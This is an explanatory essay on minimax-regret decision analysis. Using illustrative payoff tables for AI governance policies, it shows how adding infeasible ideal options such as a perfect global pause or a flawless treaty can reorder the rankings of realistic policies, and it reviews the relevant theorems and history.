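# How infeasible ideal options change minimax-regret rankings of AI policies

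## What is minimax regret, and why does it need a best option in every scenario?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when the decision maker can describe the possible futures but has no agreed probabilities for them. The decision maker works out how far each option falls short of the best one available in each future, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Researchers have proposed the rule for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022). British energy planners call it least worst regret. Governments deciding what to do about advanced AI face a similar problem, since well-informed people forecast very different futures. But the order in which the rule ranks two AI policies can depend on whether a third is on the list, even if nobody could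 carry out that third policy.

### The formula and a small case

An *option* is a policy that the analysis treats as open to the decision maker, and the *option menu*, M, is the full list of options. A *scenario* is one way the world may be or develop, outside the decision maker's control. The *payoff* u(x, s) measures how good the result of option x is in scenario s, on one scale common to all scenarios. The *benchmark* in a scenario is the highest payoff that any option on the menu reaches there, and the *regret* of an option is the benchmark minus that option's own payoff:

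R(x, s) = max{u(z, s) : z in M} − u(x, s)

An option's *maximum regret* is its largest regret over all scenarios. Minimax regret ranks options by maximum regret, smallest first. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, interprets maximum regret as a distance from optimality, so the top-ranked option is the one uniformly nearest to the best.

A payoff by itself therefore doesn't determine regret. Regret is the best payoff available in a scenario minus the payoff of the chosen option, so calculating it requires a best option in every scenario. A payoff of 60 points means zero regret if no other option would have done better in that scenario, but 40 points of regret if the best option would have brought 100. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, preferred to call this quantity "loss", because "regret" suggests an emotion and implies that the decision maker eventually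 learns how large the mistake was, which may never happen.

Suppose a government must choose between voluntary standards and licensing, which would require a permit to train the largest AI models. Advanced AI turns out to be hard to control in one scenario and easy to control in the other. The payoffs are made up, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | AI hard to control | AI easy to control | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
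|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 30 (regret 0) | 60 (regret 30) | 30 | 30 |
| Voluntary standards | 10 (regret 20) | 90 (regret 0) | 10 | 20 |
| Benchmark | 30 | 90 | | |

If AI is hard to control, licensing is the better option, so its 30 points are the benchmark and voluntary standards fall 20 points short. If AI is easy to control, voluntary standards set the benchmark at 90 points and licensing falls 30 short. Minimax regret ranks voluntary standards first because their largest shortfall is 20 points, compared with 30 for licensing.

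*Maximin*, which ranks options by their worst payoff, highest first, gives the opposite ranking. It favors licensing, whose worst payoff is 30, over voluntary standards, whose worst payoff is 10. Ranking by expected payoff requires a probability for each scenario. If p is the probability that AI is hard to control, licensing averages 60 − 30p and voluntary standards average 90 − 80p, so licensing ranks higher when p is above 0.6.

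With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret always selects the same option as expected payoff with equal probabilities. With three of each, it can select an option that no set of probabilities would make best on average. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, the first option has regrets of 4, 3 and 3 across the three scenarios, the second 0, 5 and 2, and the third 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret selects the first option. On average, that option beats the third only if the first scenario has a probability of at least three quarters, and then the second option, which has no regret in that scenario, is far better than either.

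### Why planners like it

The most obvious attraction of minimax regret is that it doesn't require probabilities. Anderson and Zachary use the example of home heating in Britain, which may move to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps depending on government action, technology and public attitudes. They see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the outcomes, but a planner still has to decide what to build. A mechanical procedure also protects a public body from suspicion of favouritism when its spending enriches some firms and not others. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule on similar grounds for elected politicians, who may have to justify a choice once everyone can see what would have worked better.

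Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a very few scenarios. The method gives every included scenario full weight, however far-fetched it is.

The other attraction of minimax regret is that it gives little weight to scenarios in which the choice hardly matters. If we add to the table a war that halts AI development, with a payoff of 2 under licensing and 3 under voluntary standards, maximin switches from licensing to voluntary standards because of that one-point difference, since the war contains the worst payoff for both. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe as a central objection to maximin that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs regardless of how low they are. Under minimax regret, the war adds a regret of 1 for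 licensing and 0 for voluntary standards, both well below the maximum.

The same subtraction removes anything that a scenario adds to or takes from every option equally. In the heating example, a future with hydrogen requires expensive pipes and plants whatever the planner decides about electricity generation. Those costs are hard to estimate and would dominate a rule based on worst total cost, but they cancel out of regret. The evidence that this leads to better decisions overall is modest. When Anderson and Zachary drew costs at random for three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, minimising the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.3429 and minimising the worst regret to 0.3286, about 4 per cent less.

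Minimax regret appeals to someone choosing AI policy mostly because forecasters disagree. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that some commentators hope advanced AI will solve problems from cancer to climate change, while others warn of consequences as bad as human extinction. They use the term "dueling certitudes" for cases where people hold strong, contradictory beliefs without a credible foundation. Given the payoffs in the table above, a forecaster who puts the chance of the hard-to-control scenario at 80 per cent will want licensing, and one who puts it at 20 per cent will want voluntary standards. Both can accept the same payoffs and regrets without changing their forecasts.

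Savage developed a version of the rule for this sort of group, whose members share values but not probabilities, as jurors are supposed to. A member's personal loss from an option is the expected payoff of the option that member thinks best, minus the expected payoff of the option being considered. The 80 per cent forecaster expects 36 points from licensing and 26 from voluntary standards, and so loses 10 if the group adopts voluntary standards. The 20 per cent forecaster expects 54 and 74, and so loses 20 if the group adopts licensing. The group picks voluntary standards because the largest personal loss is then 10 points, rather than 20.

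Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion held by one person counts as much as one held by a hundred. He also found minimax regret persuasive mainly when the smallest achievable maximum regret is small compared with the regret that the other serious options risk. The table's 20 against 30 would not have persuaded him much.

### Where the rule came from

The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a related principle in 1939. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts his suggestion that a statistician who does not want to rely on prior probabilities might reasonably choose the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. In terms of payoffs, this rule is maximin. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's work in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), where he objected that the principle was "ultra-pessimistic" and replaced loss with regret. He later played down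 his originality. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best attainable payoff is zero in every scenario, so regret is the payoff with its sign reversed, and maximin and minimax regret coincide.

Savage illustrates the difference with a man whose ladder may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another is worth −1 point in either case. Using it is worth 1 point if it is sound and −10 if it is not, because he is injured. Under maximin, he should throw the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because any fallible test leaves some chance of injury. Minimax regret responds to evidence. If a free test errs one time in a hundred, following its result gives a maximum expected regret of 0.09, compared with 2 for always buying a new ladder.

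In *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND Corporation study published in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor compared minimax regret with other decision criteria by the axioms each satisfies. Also in 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff published an objection that critics of the rule still raise. The objection, as Manski summarises it in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, is that minimax regret sometimes violates an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage, who reported the objection in his 1954 book, likened this behaviour to that of a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken after seeing that the butcher has geese. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

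### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Theorists use this name for more than one requirement, and the difference matters for policy rankings.

The *choice form* requires that an option chosen from a large menu still be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. A customer who takes duck when chicken, duck and goose are on sale should still take duck after the goose has sold out. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example that violates this requirement. A player called Ida minimises maximum regret, using a range of probabilities for her opponent's move rather than a single probability. When four actions are available, she finds three of them, u, m and c, equally acceptable. When u is removed, only c is acceptable, even though nothing about m has changed.

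The *ranking form* applies to the whole order and requires that a third option never change how two others compare, whether it joins the menu, leaves it, or has its own payoffs changed. Maximin and expected payoff (with fixed probabilities) both satisfy this requirement because an option's score depends only on its own row of the table. Under minimax regret, the score also depends on the benchmarks, which any option on the menu can set.

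Suppose A ranks above B, and adding a new option Z puts Z first and moves B above A. This violates the ranking form because A and B switch order, but it doesn't violate the choice form because the new winner, Z, was not on the smaller menu. If Z then turns out to be impossible, a decision maker who falls back on the runner-up will adopt B, even though A would have ranked first in an analysis without Z. An analyst who checks only whether the winner is stable will miss this reversal.

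Eric Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* explains how the forms connect. The choice form alone does not guarantee that a single ordering of all the options accounts for a person's choice from every menu. The guarantee holds when the choice form is combined with a condition on ties: if two options are both acceptable on a small menu, then on any larger menu either both are acceptable or neither is. With such an ordering, adding a third option cannot change how the other two rank. Minimax regret supplies no such ordering, so recent theory, including *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), describes the rule by what it selects from each menu.

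### Idealised options

In the theory, the benchmark is the best result the decision maker can actually achieve. Dominitz and Manski describe a decision maker who wants the best feasible action in a choice set fixed in advance. But an analyst can also enter payoffs for an option that does not exist, because the formula works the same way whether or not an option is feasible.

An *idealised option* is one whose stated payoff assumes powers, compliance or competence that the decision maker cannot secure. One example is a perfect global pause on AI, in which every company and government stops training more capable systems on the same day, nobody cheats, and work resumes only when it is safe. Another is a flawless treaty, in which every state that matters signs, inspectors catch every violation, and the parties always act on the findings.

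These options are idealised because of the payoffs assigned to them, whatever they are called. A report might use the label "global pause" for a pause that most large developers join, some evade and a few abandon after a year, but that is an ordinary option with a lower payoff. It also matters who is choosing. A single government can propose, negotiate and sign a treaty, but it cannot bring one about alone, so the payoff for that option has to allow for the talks failing or the other parties cheating. If an analyst instead enters the payoff of a perfect pause or a treaty that works perfectly, the benchmark in the hard-to-control scenario may rise from the 30 points that licensing can earn there to a figure that no available policy can reach.

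## How can a policy that nobody can carry out reorder the ones that can be?

An unattainable policy reorders the attainable ones by raising the benchmark in some scenario. This adds the same number of points to every attainable policy's shortfall in that scenario, but minimax regret counts only each policy's largest shortfall. The extra points count in full against a policy whose largest shortfall was already in that scenario, and may not count at all against one whose largest shortfall is in another. In the example below, which has three scenarios and three attainable policies, adding a perfect pause moves the last-ranked policy to first place. The payoffs replace those of the smaller example and are again made up for illustration.

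### Three realistic policies and two ideals

A national government has to choose an AI policy before it knows which of three scenarios it is in. In scenario H, powerful AI arrives soon and alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is hard. In scenario M, powerful AI arrives soon but alignment is manageable. In scenario S, AI progress is slow.

Light regulation scores 10 in H, 90 in M and 80 in S. The essay *Radical Optionality* sets out a similar strategy, which is to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate later.

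Licensing scores 30, 75 and 70. It gives up some of the benefits of fast development for some protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines a related rule, under which developers could release a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) only when the government can assure the public that it is safe. Opponents could challenge even this ordinary option under the First Amendment or administrative law.

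A domestic slowdown scores 40, 45 and 50. Of the three policies, it protects best if alignment is hard, though not very well, because foreign developers carry on. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one way to do it. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for openly published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

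The perfect pause has payoffs of 90 in H, 50 in M and 55 in S. Full compliance makes the payoff in H very high, while delay lowers the payoffs in M and S. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) draft an agreement with a similar aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

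The other ideal is a flawless benefit-sharing treaty under which development continues. It scores 20, 110 and 60, on a scale that can go above 100. If alignment is tractable, countries avoid a race and share the gains. If alignment is hard, they build the dangerous systems together. A similar real proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, where AGI means AI that matches people at most tasks. Forethought compares such a project with a US-only government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project, because how desirable it is depends on the realistic alternatives.

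The table gives each option's regrets in the order H, M, S, with the maximum after the arrow.

| | Payoffs | Realistic menu | With perfect pause | With flawless treaty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | | 40, 90, 80 | 90, 90, 80 | 40, 110, 80 | 90, 110, 80 |
| Light regulation | 10, 90, 80 | 30, 0, 0 → 30 | 80, 0, 0 → 80 | 30, 20, 0 → 30 | 80, 20, 0 → 80 |
| Licensing | 30, 75, 70 | 10, 15, 10 → 15 | 60, 15, 10 → 60 | 10, 35, 10 → 35 | 60, 35, 10 → 60 |
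| Domestic slowdown | 40, 45, 50 | 0, 45, 30 → 45 | 50, 45, 30 → 50 | 0, 65, 30 → 65 | 50, 65, 30 → 65 |
| Perfect pause | 90, 50, 55 | | 0, 40, 25 → 40 | | 0, 60, 25 → 60 |
| Flawless treaty | 20, 110, 60 | | | 20, 0, 20 → 20 | 70, 0, 20 → 70 |
| Realistic options, best first | | Licensing, light regulation, slowdown | Slowdown, licensing, light regulation | Light regulation, licensing, slowdown | Licensing, slowdown, light regulation |

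On the realistic menu, slowdown is the benchmark in H, and light regulation is the benchmark in M and S. Licensing is not the best policy in any scenario, but it ranks first because its maximum regret is only 15. Light regulation has a maximum regret of 30, which occurs in H, and slowdown has a maximum of 45, which occurs in M, where it achieves half as much as light regulation.

### What changes when the ideals join the menu

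Adding the perfect pause raises the benchmark in H from 40 to 90. It doesn't change the benchmarks in M and S, because its values there, 50 and 55, are lower than light regulation's. The realistic policies' regrets therefore change only in H, where each rises by 50: light regulation from 30 to 80, licensing from 10 to 60, and slowdown from 0 to 50.

The maximum regrets rise by very different amounts. Light regulation already had its highest regret in H, so its maximum rises by the full 50 points. Licensing had a maximum of 15, in M, but its regret in H is now 60, so its maximum rises by 45. Slowdown already had a regret of 45 in M, so its new regret of 50 in H raises its maximum by only 5. Slowdown now ranks ahead of licensing and light regulation, although the three policies and the three scenarios have not changed.

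Savage would also have found this ranking less persuasive than the one that favored licensing, because slowdown's maximum regret of 50 is a larger fraction of its rivals' 60 and 80 than licensing's 15 was of 30 and 45.

The flawless treaty instead raises the benchmark in M, from 90 to 110. This adds 20 to each realistic policy's regret in that scenario: light regulation goes from 0 to 20, licensing from 15 to 35, and slowdown from 45 to 65. M was already the worst scenario for licensing and slowdown, so their maximum regrets also rise by 20. Light regulation still has its highest regret in H, so its maximum stays at 30 and it moves ahead of licensing, whose maximum is now 35.

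In both cases, the policy that benefits was already the best of the three in the scenario whose benchmark went up. Slowdown was best in H, and light regulation was best in M. Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result.

With both ideals on the menu, the realistic policies have the H regrets from the pause column and the M regrets from the treaty column. Licensing again ranks first among them, with a maximum regret of 60 in H, followed by slowdown with 65 in M and light regulation with 80 in H. The treaty also raises the pause's regret in M from 40 to 60, so the pause only ties with licensing. The pause raises the treaty's regret in H from 20 to 70, so the treaty ranks below slowdown.

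Licensing ranks first on both the realistic menu and the menu with both ideals, but its place on the second menu depends on the two ideals roughly offsetting each other. An analyst who compared only these menus might miss this and think the ranking is stable. Dropping only the treaty as unrealistic puts slowdown first, while dropping only the pause puts light regulation first. Even with both ideals included, light regulation falls from second place on the realistic menu to last.

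### How high the benchmark has to rise

The perfect pause affects the realistic policies only through one number, the benchmark in H. Call it b, and hold the benchmarks in M and S at 90 and 80. The maximum regrets are then

- light regulation: b − 10
- licensing: the larger of b − 30 and 15
- slowdown: the larger of b − 40 and 45

Light regulation has no regret in M or S, so its maximum regret is b − 10, which rises with b. Slowdown's maximum regret stays at 45 until b reaches 85. It falls below light regulation's once b − 10 exceeds 45, which gives a switching value of 55, and below licensing's once b − 30 exceeds 45, which gives a switching value of 75.

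| Benchmark in H | Light regulation | Licensing | Slowdown | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 15 | 45 | Licensing, light regulation, slowdown |
| 55 | 45 | 25 | 45 | Licensing, then the other two level |
| 65 | 55 | 35 | 45 | Licensing, slowdown, light regulation |
| 75 | 65 | 45 | 45 | Licensing and slowdown level, then light regulation |
| 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | Slowdown, licensing, light regulation |

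Above 85, all three maximums come from H and rise together, so slowdown keeps a lead of 10 points over licensing and 30 over light regulation. The realistic policies are then ranked by their payoffs in H, so raising the pause's payoff from 90 to 900 points would not change their order.

The switching values depend on the payoffs assumed. Each is the sum of slowdown's regret in M and the rival policy's payoff in H, which is 45 + 10 for light regulation and 45 + 30 for licensing. If slowdown's payoff in M were 35 instead of 45, the switching values would be 65 and 85, and including the perfect pause would still put slowdown first. If its payoff were 30, slowdown would only tie with licensing at a benchmark of 90. A 15-point disagreement about slowdown's payoff when alignment is tractable is therefore enough to remove the reversal.

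The same calculation for the treaty gives a much narrower margin. If c is the benchmark in M and the pause is not on the menu, licensing has a maximum regret of c − 75, while light regulation's is 30 for any c up to 120. Light regulation therefore ranks above licensing when c is above 105. A treaty worth 110 exceeds that threshold by 5 points, and one worth 100 would have left licensing ahead.

Switching values are useful because estimates of what an ideal would achieve vary widely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a leading and a trailing country developing AI. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 7 per cent if both pause for 24 months and comply fully. If each percentage point of risk is worth one point of payoff in H, moving from the one-sided pause to the mutual one would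 add 22 points to slowdown's 40. The resulting benchmark of 62 would put slowdown ahead of light regulation but not ahead of licensing.

The 7 per cent also depends on what happens after the pause. Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its development. If the trailing country's programme also runs to completion, the same 24-month pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe. Anyone who enters 90 for a perfect pause is therefore assuming something about what happens afterwards, as well as full compliance.

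A government could also choose to try for a pause and fall back on a domestic slowdown if the talks fail. If the attempt succeeds with probability p and negotiating does not itself lower the payoff, its average payoff in H is 40 + 50p. The benchmark then passes 55 only if the chance of success is above 30 per cent, and passes 75 only if it is above 70 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode, report that the forecasters behind Plan A, a proposed international deal to slow AI development, put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. At those odds the benchmark would be between 42.5 and 50, and the realistic policies would keep their original order instead of reversing as they do when a perfect pause is treated as certain.

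An ideal policy can also enter the benchmark without anyone listing it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) measures a climate policy's regret against the best result any policy could achieve in each modelled state of the world, which the researchers find by optimisation. If an AI study did the same with a model that lets AI training stop everywhere at once, the optimiser would find the perfect pause for scenario H, even if the study compared only three modest policies.

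Analysts can avoid this reordering by treating other countries' actions as part of the scenario. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, began with more than forty policy options and examined how they would perform in five possible AI futures. It treats negotiated development pauses as something that may happen in one of those futures, called Diplomacy. In a regret table, a pause treated this way would change what each policy achieves in that scenario, but it would not be a rival option that sets the benchmark.

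### An ideal that ranks first and one that does not

When the perfect pause is included among the options, it ranks first, with a maximum regret of 40. The government cannot carry it out, so it comes off the list. *Decision Structuring with Phantom Alternatives* calls an option like this a phantom alternative, meaning one that looks real but is unavailable when the time comes to decide.

What the government does next depends on how the analyst removes the pause. If the analyst only deletes its row and picks the runner-up, the government gets slowdown, because the benchmark in H is still 90. If the analyst also recalculates the benchmarks, the one in H returns to 40 and the government gets licensing. A similar effect can occur when people choose without a formula. *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore* (2009) reports experiments in which the remaining options attracted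 different shares of choices depending on whether an option was withdrawn after people could choose it or was unavailable from the start. The paper's likely explanation is that people had changed how much weight they gave to different criteria, whereas the cause here is an outdated number in the benchmark row.

This case breaks the ranking form of independence, because licensing and slowdown swap ranks, but not the choice form, because the pause comes first on every menu that includes it and any of the three realistic policies. The choice form does not cover menus without the pause, which are the only ones the government really has.

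Including the perfect pause can put slowdown first, but it can also eliminate slowdown if the analyst removes dominated options before impossible ones. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski describe removing dominated options as the first step of a decision, and one that almost all researchers accept. The pause dominates slowdown: it yields 90 against 40 in H, 50 against 45 in M, and 55 against 50 in S. An analyst who starts with this step will therefore delete slowdown, then delete the pause as impossible, and never reconsider slowdown.

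American poultry farmers have had this problem when choosing hens. Some of the best performers in official egg-laying tests are experimental or imported breeds that nobody can buy, and farmers sometimes find this out only after dominance comparisons have cut hundreds of breeds to a few.

Now suppose the pause is just as effective in H but does worse everywhere else, perhaps because enforcement is harsher and work takes longer to resume. Its payoffs are 90, 30 and 35, and its regrets are 0, 60 and 45, so its maximum regret is 60. The realistic policies have the same regrets as with the original pause, because both versions of the pause have the highest payoff in H, 90, and neither has the highest payoff anywhere else.

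| | Maximum regret without the costlier pause | Maximum regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 30 | 80 |
| Licensing | 15 | 60 |
| Domestic slowdown | 45 | 50 |
| Costlier pause | | 60 |

The rule now selects slowdown outright from the four options, but if the analyst removes the costlier pause, which the rule did not select, the choice becomes licensing. This breaks the choice form as well as the ranking form. The costlier pause ties with licensing at 60, but the result doesn't depend on that tie. If the pause's payoff in M were one point lower, it would rank below licensing too, and slowdown would still be first.

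The two cases differ in how the pause compares with slowdown. Slowdown has a maximum regret of 50 whenever the benchmark in H is 90, so the pause ranks first if its maximum regret is below 50. This requires a payoff above 40 in M and above 30 in S. The perfect pause meets both conditions, but the costlier pause fails the one in M.

The costlier pause is probably more troublesome in practice. When an impossible policy ranks first, somebody is likely to object that it can't be carried out and ask for a new calculation. But the costlier pause ranks below a domestic slowdown, which the government could start next month. Nobody has much reason to check whether a rejected option was feasible, even though the slowdown ranks first because that option was included.

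In *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, Zalkind (2008) classes a reversal as unjustified if adding a less attractive option makes the method reverse the original options, even though the decision maker had the chance to revise every earlier assessment and revised none. Here all nine payoffs of the realistic policies stay the same, so by this test the reversal comes from the method and not from anything the government has learned about AI.

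The example also works with only two realistic policies and two scenarios. In an exercise in University of Washington's *Decision Theory*, students look for six payoffs for which minimax regret selects one of two actions, but switches to the other when a third is added. One solution gives licensing a payoff of 30 in H and 75 in M, slowdown 40 and 45, and a pause 90 and 20. With only licensing and slowdown available, their maximum regrets are 10 and 30, so the rule selects licensing. Adding the pause changes the maximum regrets to 60 for licensing and 50 for slowdown, with 55 for the pause, so the rule selects slowdown.

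## What does decision theory prove about adding an option?

A new option can reorder the old ones only if it beats all of them in at least one scenario. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an existing option is strictly the best in some scenario, adding one well-chosen option will make that existing option the minimax-regret winner. They also prove that under every continuous rule based on regrets, adding an option can change how the existing ones rank, unless the rule amounts to giving the scenarios fixed probabilities.

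### The lift formula

Write B(s) for the benchmark in scenario s on the old menu, and suppose someone adds an option z. The *lift* in scenario s is the amount by which z raises the benchmark there,

d(s) = max{0, u(z, s) − B(s)}

which is never negative. The old options keep their payoffs, so each one's regret in s rises by exactly d(s), and its new maximum regret is

max over s of [R(x, s) + d(s)]

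The formula also covers adding several options at once, if u(z, s) is the highest payoff among the new options in each scenario. In the worked AI table, the perfect pause has lifts of 50, 0 and 0 in scenarios H, M and S, and the flawless treaty has lifts of 0, 20 and 0.

If the lift is the same in every scenario, every maximum regret rises by that amount and the ranking stays the same. Uneven lifts can change the ranking, but each maximum regret still rises by at least the smallest lift and at most the largest. Two options therefore cannot change places if their maximum regrets differ by more than the gap between the largest and smallest lifts. The treaty's lifts range from 0 to 20, so adding it could not have reversed licensing and slowdown, whose maximum regrets on the realistic menu were 15 and 45, a difference of 30.

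If a new option raises the benchmark in scenario k by at least the highest maximum regret on the old menu, and no other benchmark moves, every old option then has its largest regret in k. The rule therefore ranks the old options by their payoffs in k alone. The highest maximum regret on the realistic AI menu was slowdown's 45, so an increase of 45 in H is enough to have this effect, which is why raising the benchmark there beyond 85 made no further difference to the order. A smaller increase confined to k can move one old option ahead of another only if that option does better in k.

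Adding an ideal option may also raise every benchmark to the same level, c. Regret is then c − u(x, s), which is largest where the payoff is lowest, so minimax regret gives the same ranking as maximin, the pessimistic rule that Savage introduced regret to avoid. An analyst could easily do this by accident, by giving an ideal AI policy 100 points in every scenario simply because it is ideal. The maximum regrets would then be 90 for light regulation, 70 for licensing and 60 for slowdown, which ranks the policies by their worst payoffs.

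An option that doesn't exceed the old benchmark in any scenario has no lift, so it cannot change the order of the others. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, makes the equivalent point that removing an option changes regrets only if that option was the best in some scenario. An option with no lift can still rank first. For example, a policy with payoffs of 35, 85 and 75 would fall 5 points short of the benchmark in each AI scenario, giving it a maximum regret of 5, while licensing, light regulation and slowdown would keep theirs of 15, 30 and 45. If that policy turned out to be impossible, the analyst could delete it and choose the runner-up without recalculating regrets.

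Zachary's point also applies when the options form a continuous range. Suppose a government must choose an AI pause of between 0 and 24 months. A pause of x months has a payoff of x if alignment is hard and 24 − x if it is manageable. The benchmark is 24 in both cases, so the regrets are 24 − x and x, and minimax regret selects 12 months.

Suppose no pause could hold for more than 12 months, and the analyst removes the longer ones from the menu. The benchmark when alignment is hard falls to 12, the regrets become 12 − x and x, and minimax regret selects 6 months, even though a 12-month pause is still available. With these payoffs, minimax regret always selects half the longest pause on the menu. Maximin selects 12 months from both menus.

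### Choosing the winner by adding a loser

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives an example of how adding a poor option can change the minimax-regret choice. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down stairs and broken either one or ten of them. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in either case. Opening the box to check first is worth 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. The maximum regrets are 10,000 for continuing, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot should check.

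Halpern and Leung then add a gamble that doubles the gains and losses of continuing. It raises the benchmark for one broken cupcake from 10,000 to 20,000 and leaves the other benchmark unchanged. Maximum regret is now 14,999 for checking and 20,000 for going back. It stays at 10,000 for continuing, whose regret with one broken cupcake rises from zero to 10,000 and so only matches its regret in the other scenario. The robot should therefore continue, although continuing had tied for last before the gamble was added. The gamble has a maximum regret of 20,000 and ties for last with going back.

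Anderson and Zachary's theorem generalizes this result. If option y is strictly the best on the menu in some scenario, and there is at least one other scenario, then it is always possible to design a new option that makes y the only minimax-regret choice.

The proof needs only the lift formula. Let G be the highest maximum regret on the old menu, and pick a lift L larger than G. Give the new option a payoff of B(k) + L in scenario k, and in every other scenario a payoff more than L below the benchmark. The regrets are then as follows:

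- Option y was the best in k, so its regret there is now exactly L. Elsewhere its regret is at most G, which is smaller, so its maximum regret is L.
- Every other old option was already short of the benchmark in k, so its regret there is now more than L.
- The new option has no regret in k but more than L everywhere else.

So y has the smallest maximum regret. In the AI table, slowdown is strictly the best realistic policy in H, and G is 45. A lift of 46 requires a new option worth 86 in H. If that option is worth 43 in M and 33 in S, it falls 47 points short of the benchmark in both scenarios. The maximum regrets are then 46 for slowdown, 47 for the new option, 56 for licensing and 76 for light regulation.

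The proof in the 2022 preprint of Anderson and Zachary's paper uses a smaller lift that isn't always large enough. In terms of payoffs, their lift is the lowest benchmark minus the lowest payoff in the table, or 40 − 10 = 30 here. That raises the benchmark in H to 70 and leaves licensing first, with a maximum regret of 40 against slowdown's 45. The larger lift still proves the theorem.

A campaigner who wants slowdown to win therefore only has to get the right extreme policy onto the list, and doesn't have to defend any of the numbers in slowdown's row. That policy works best if it looks bad in most scenarios.

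### How far several ideals can push a ranking

The theorem covers only options that are best in at least one scenario, which excludes licensing, for example. This restriction disappears if the analyst can add several ideals. The analyst can start with any realistic option x that no other realistic option dominates or exactly matches, and choose a constant c at least as large as x's present maximum regret. The analyst then adds one ideal for each scenario s, with a payoff of u(x, s) + c in that scenario and very low payoffs in the others.

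Every benchmark is now x's payoff plus c, so x has a regret of c in every scenario. Any other realistic option must do worse than x in at least one scenario, since otherwise it would dominate or match x. In that scenario its regret is more than c, so x ranks first. The constant c must be large enough for x's payoff plus c to reach the original benchmark in every scenario, because adding an option can raise a benchmark but never lower it.

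Here are the benchmarks that this recipe gives for each of the realistic AI policies, using the smallest permitted constant.

| Policy to put first | Benchmarks in H, M, S | Light regulation | Licensing | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 40, 120, 110 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Licensing | 45, 90, 85 | 35 | 15 | 45 |
| Slowdown | 85, 90, 95 | 75 | 55 | 45 |

The last three columns show maximum regrets. The recipe often raises benchmarks more than necessary. For example, raising only the benchmark in M above 105 is enough to move light regulation ahead of licensing.

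Adding ideal options can never put a dominated option ahead of the one that dominates it, because the dominating option has no more regret in any scenario, whatever the benchmarks are. But if an analyst may add any ideals at all, minimax regret can favor any realistic policy that passes the simple check for dominance.

These effects are harder to spot when the options are packages of measures, as AI policies usually are. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects whose payoffs simply add up. In payoff terms, the projects are worth:

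| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Project Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Project Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

If only X and Y are available, the planner can choose neither, either or both. Minimax regret selects both, with a maximum regret of 1. Adding Z makes eight packages possible. The best package in scenario C was Y alone, worth 2, and is now Y with Z, worth 4. The best values in A and B stay the same. The regret of choosing X and Y together in scenario C therefore rises from 1 to 3. Y alone has a maximum regret of 2 whether or not Z is available, so the rule now selects Y alone. Making Z available causes the planner to reject X, even though the planner doesn't adopt Z and no project affects the value of another.

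In the 2023 version of their paper, Anderson and Zachary report that the drawbacks of minimax regret remain even when they restrict how the problem is set up, so the structure of realistic problems may not prevent them.

### Only probabilities make a regret rule independent

Adding the perfect pause to the AI menu also changes the ranking if an analyst adds up the squares of each option's regrets instead of looking only at the largest one. This method counts every scenario but gives large shortfalls more weight. On the realistic menu, licensing scores 425, light regulation 900 and slowdown 2,925. With the perfect pause included, licensing scores 3,925, light regulation 6,400 and slowdown 5,425. Licensing stays first, but slowdown moves ahead of light regulation.

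By contrast, adding the pause can't change a ranking by plain average regret. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the average regrets on the realistic menu are 10 for light regulation, 11.7 for licensing and 25 for slowdown. Adding the pause raises each average by the same 16.7 points.

Anderson and Zachary prove that weighted averages of this kind are the only exception. They consider menus of at least three options and any rule that scores each option by a continuous function of its regrets, where a higher regret never improves the score. If changing a third option's payoffs never alters the order of two others, the rule must rank options by expected payoff under fixed probabilities.

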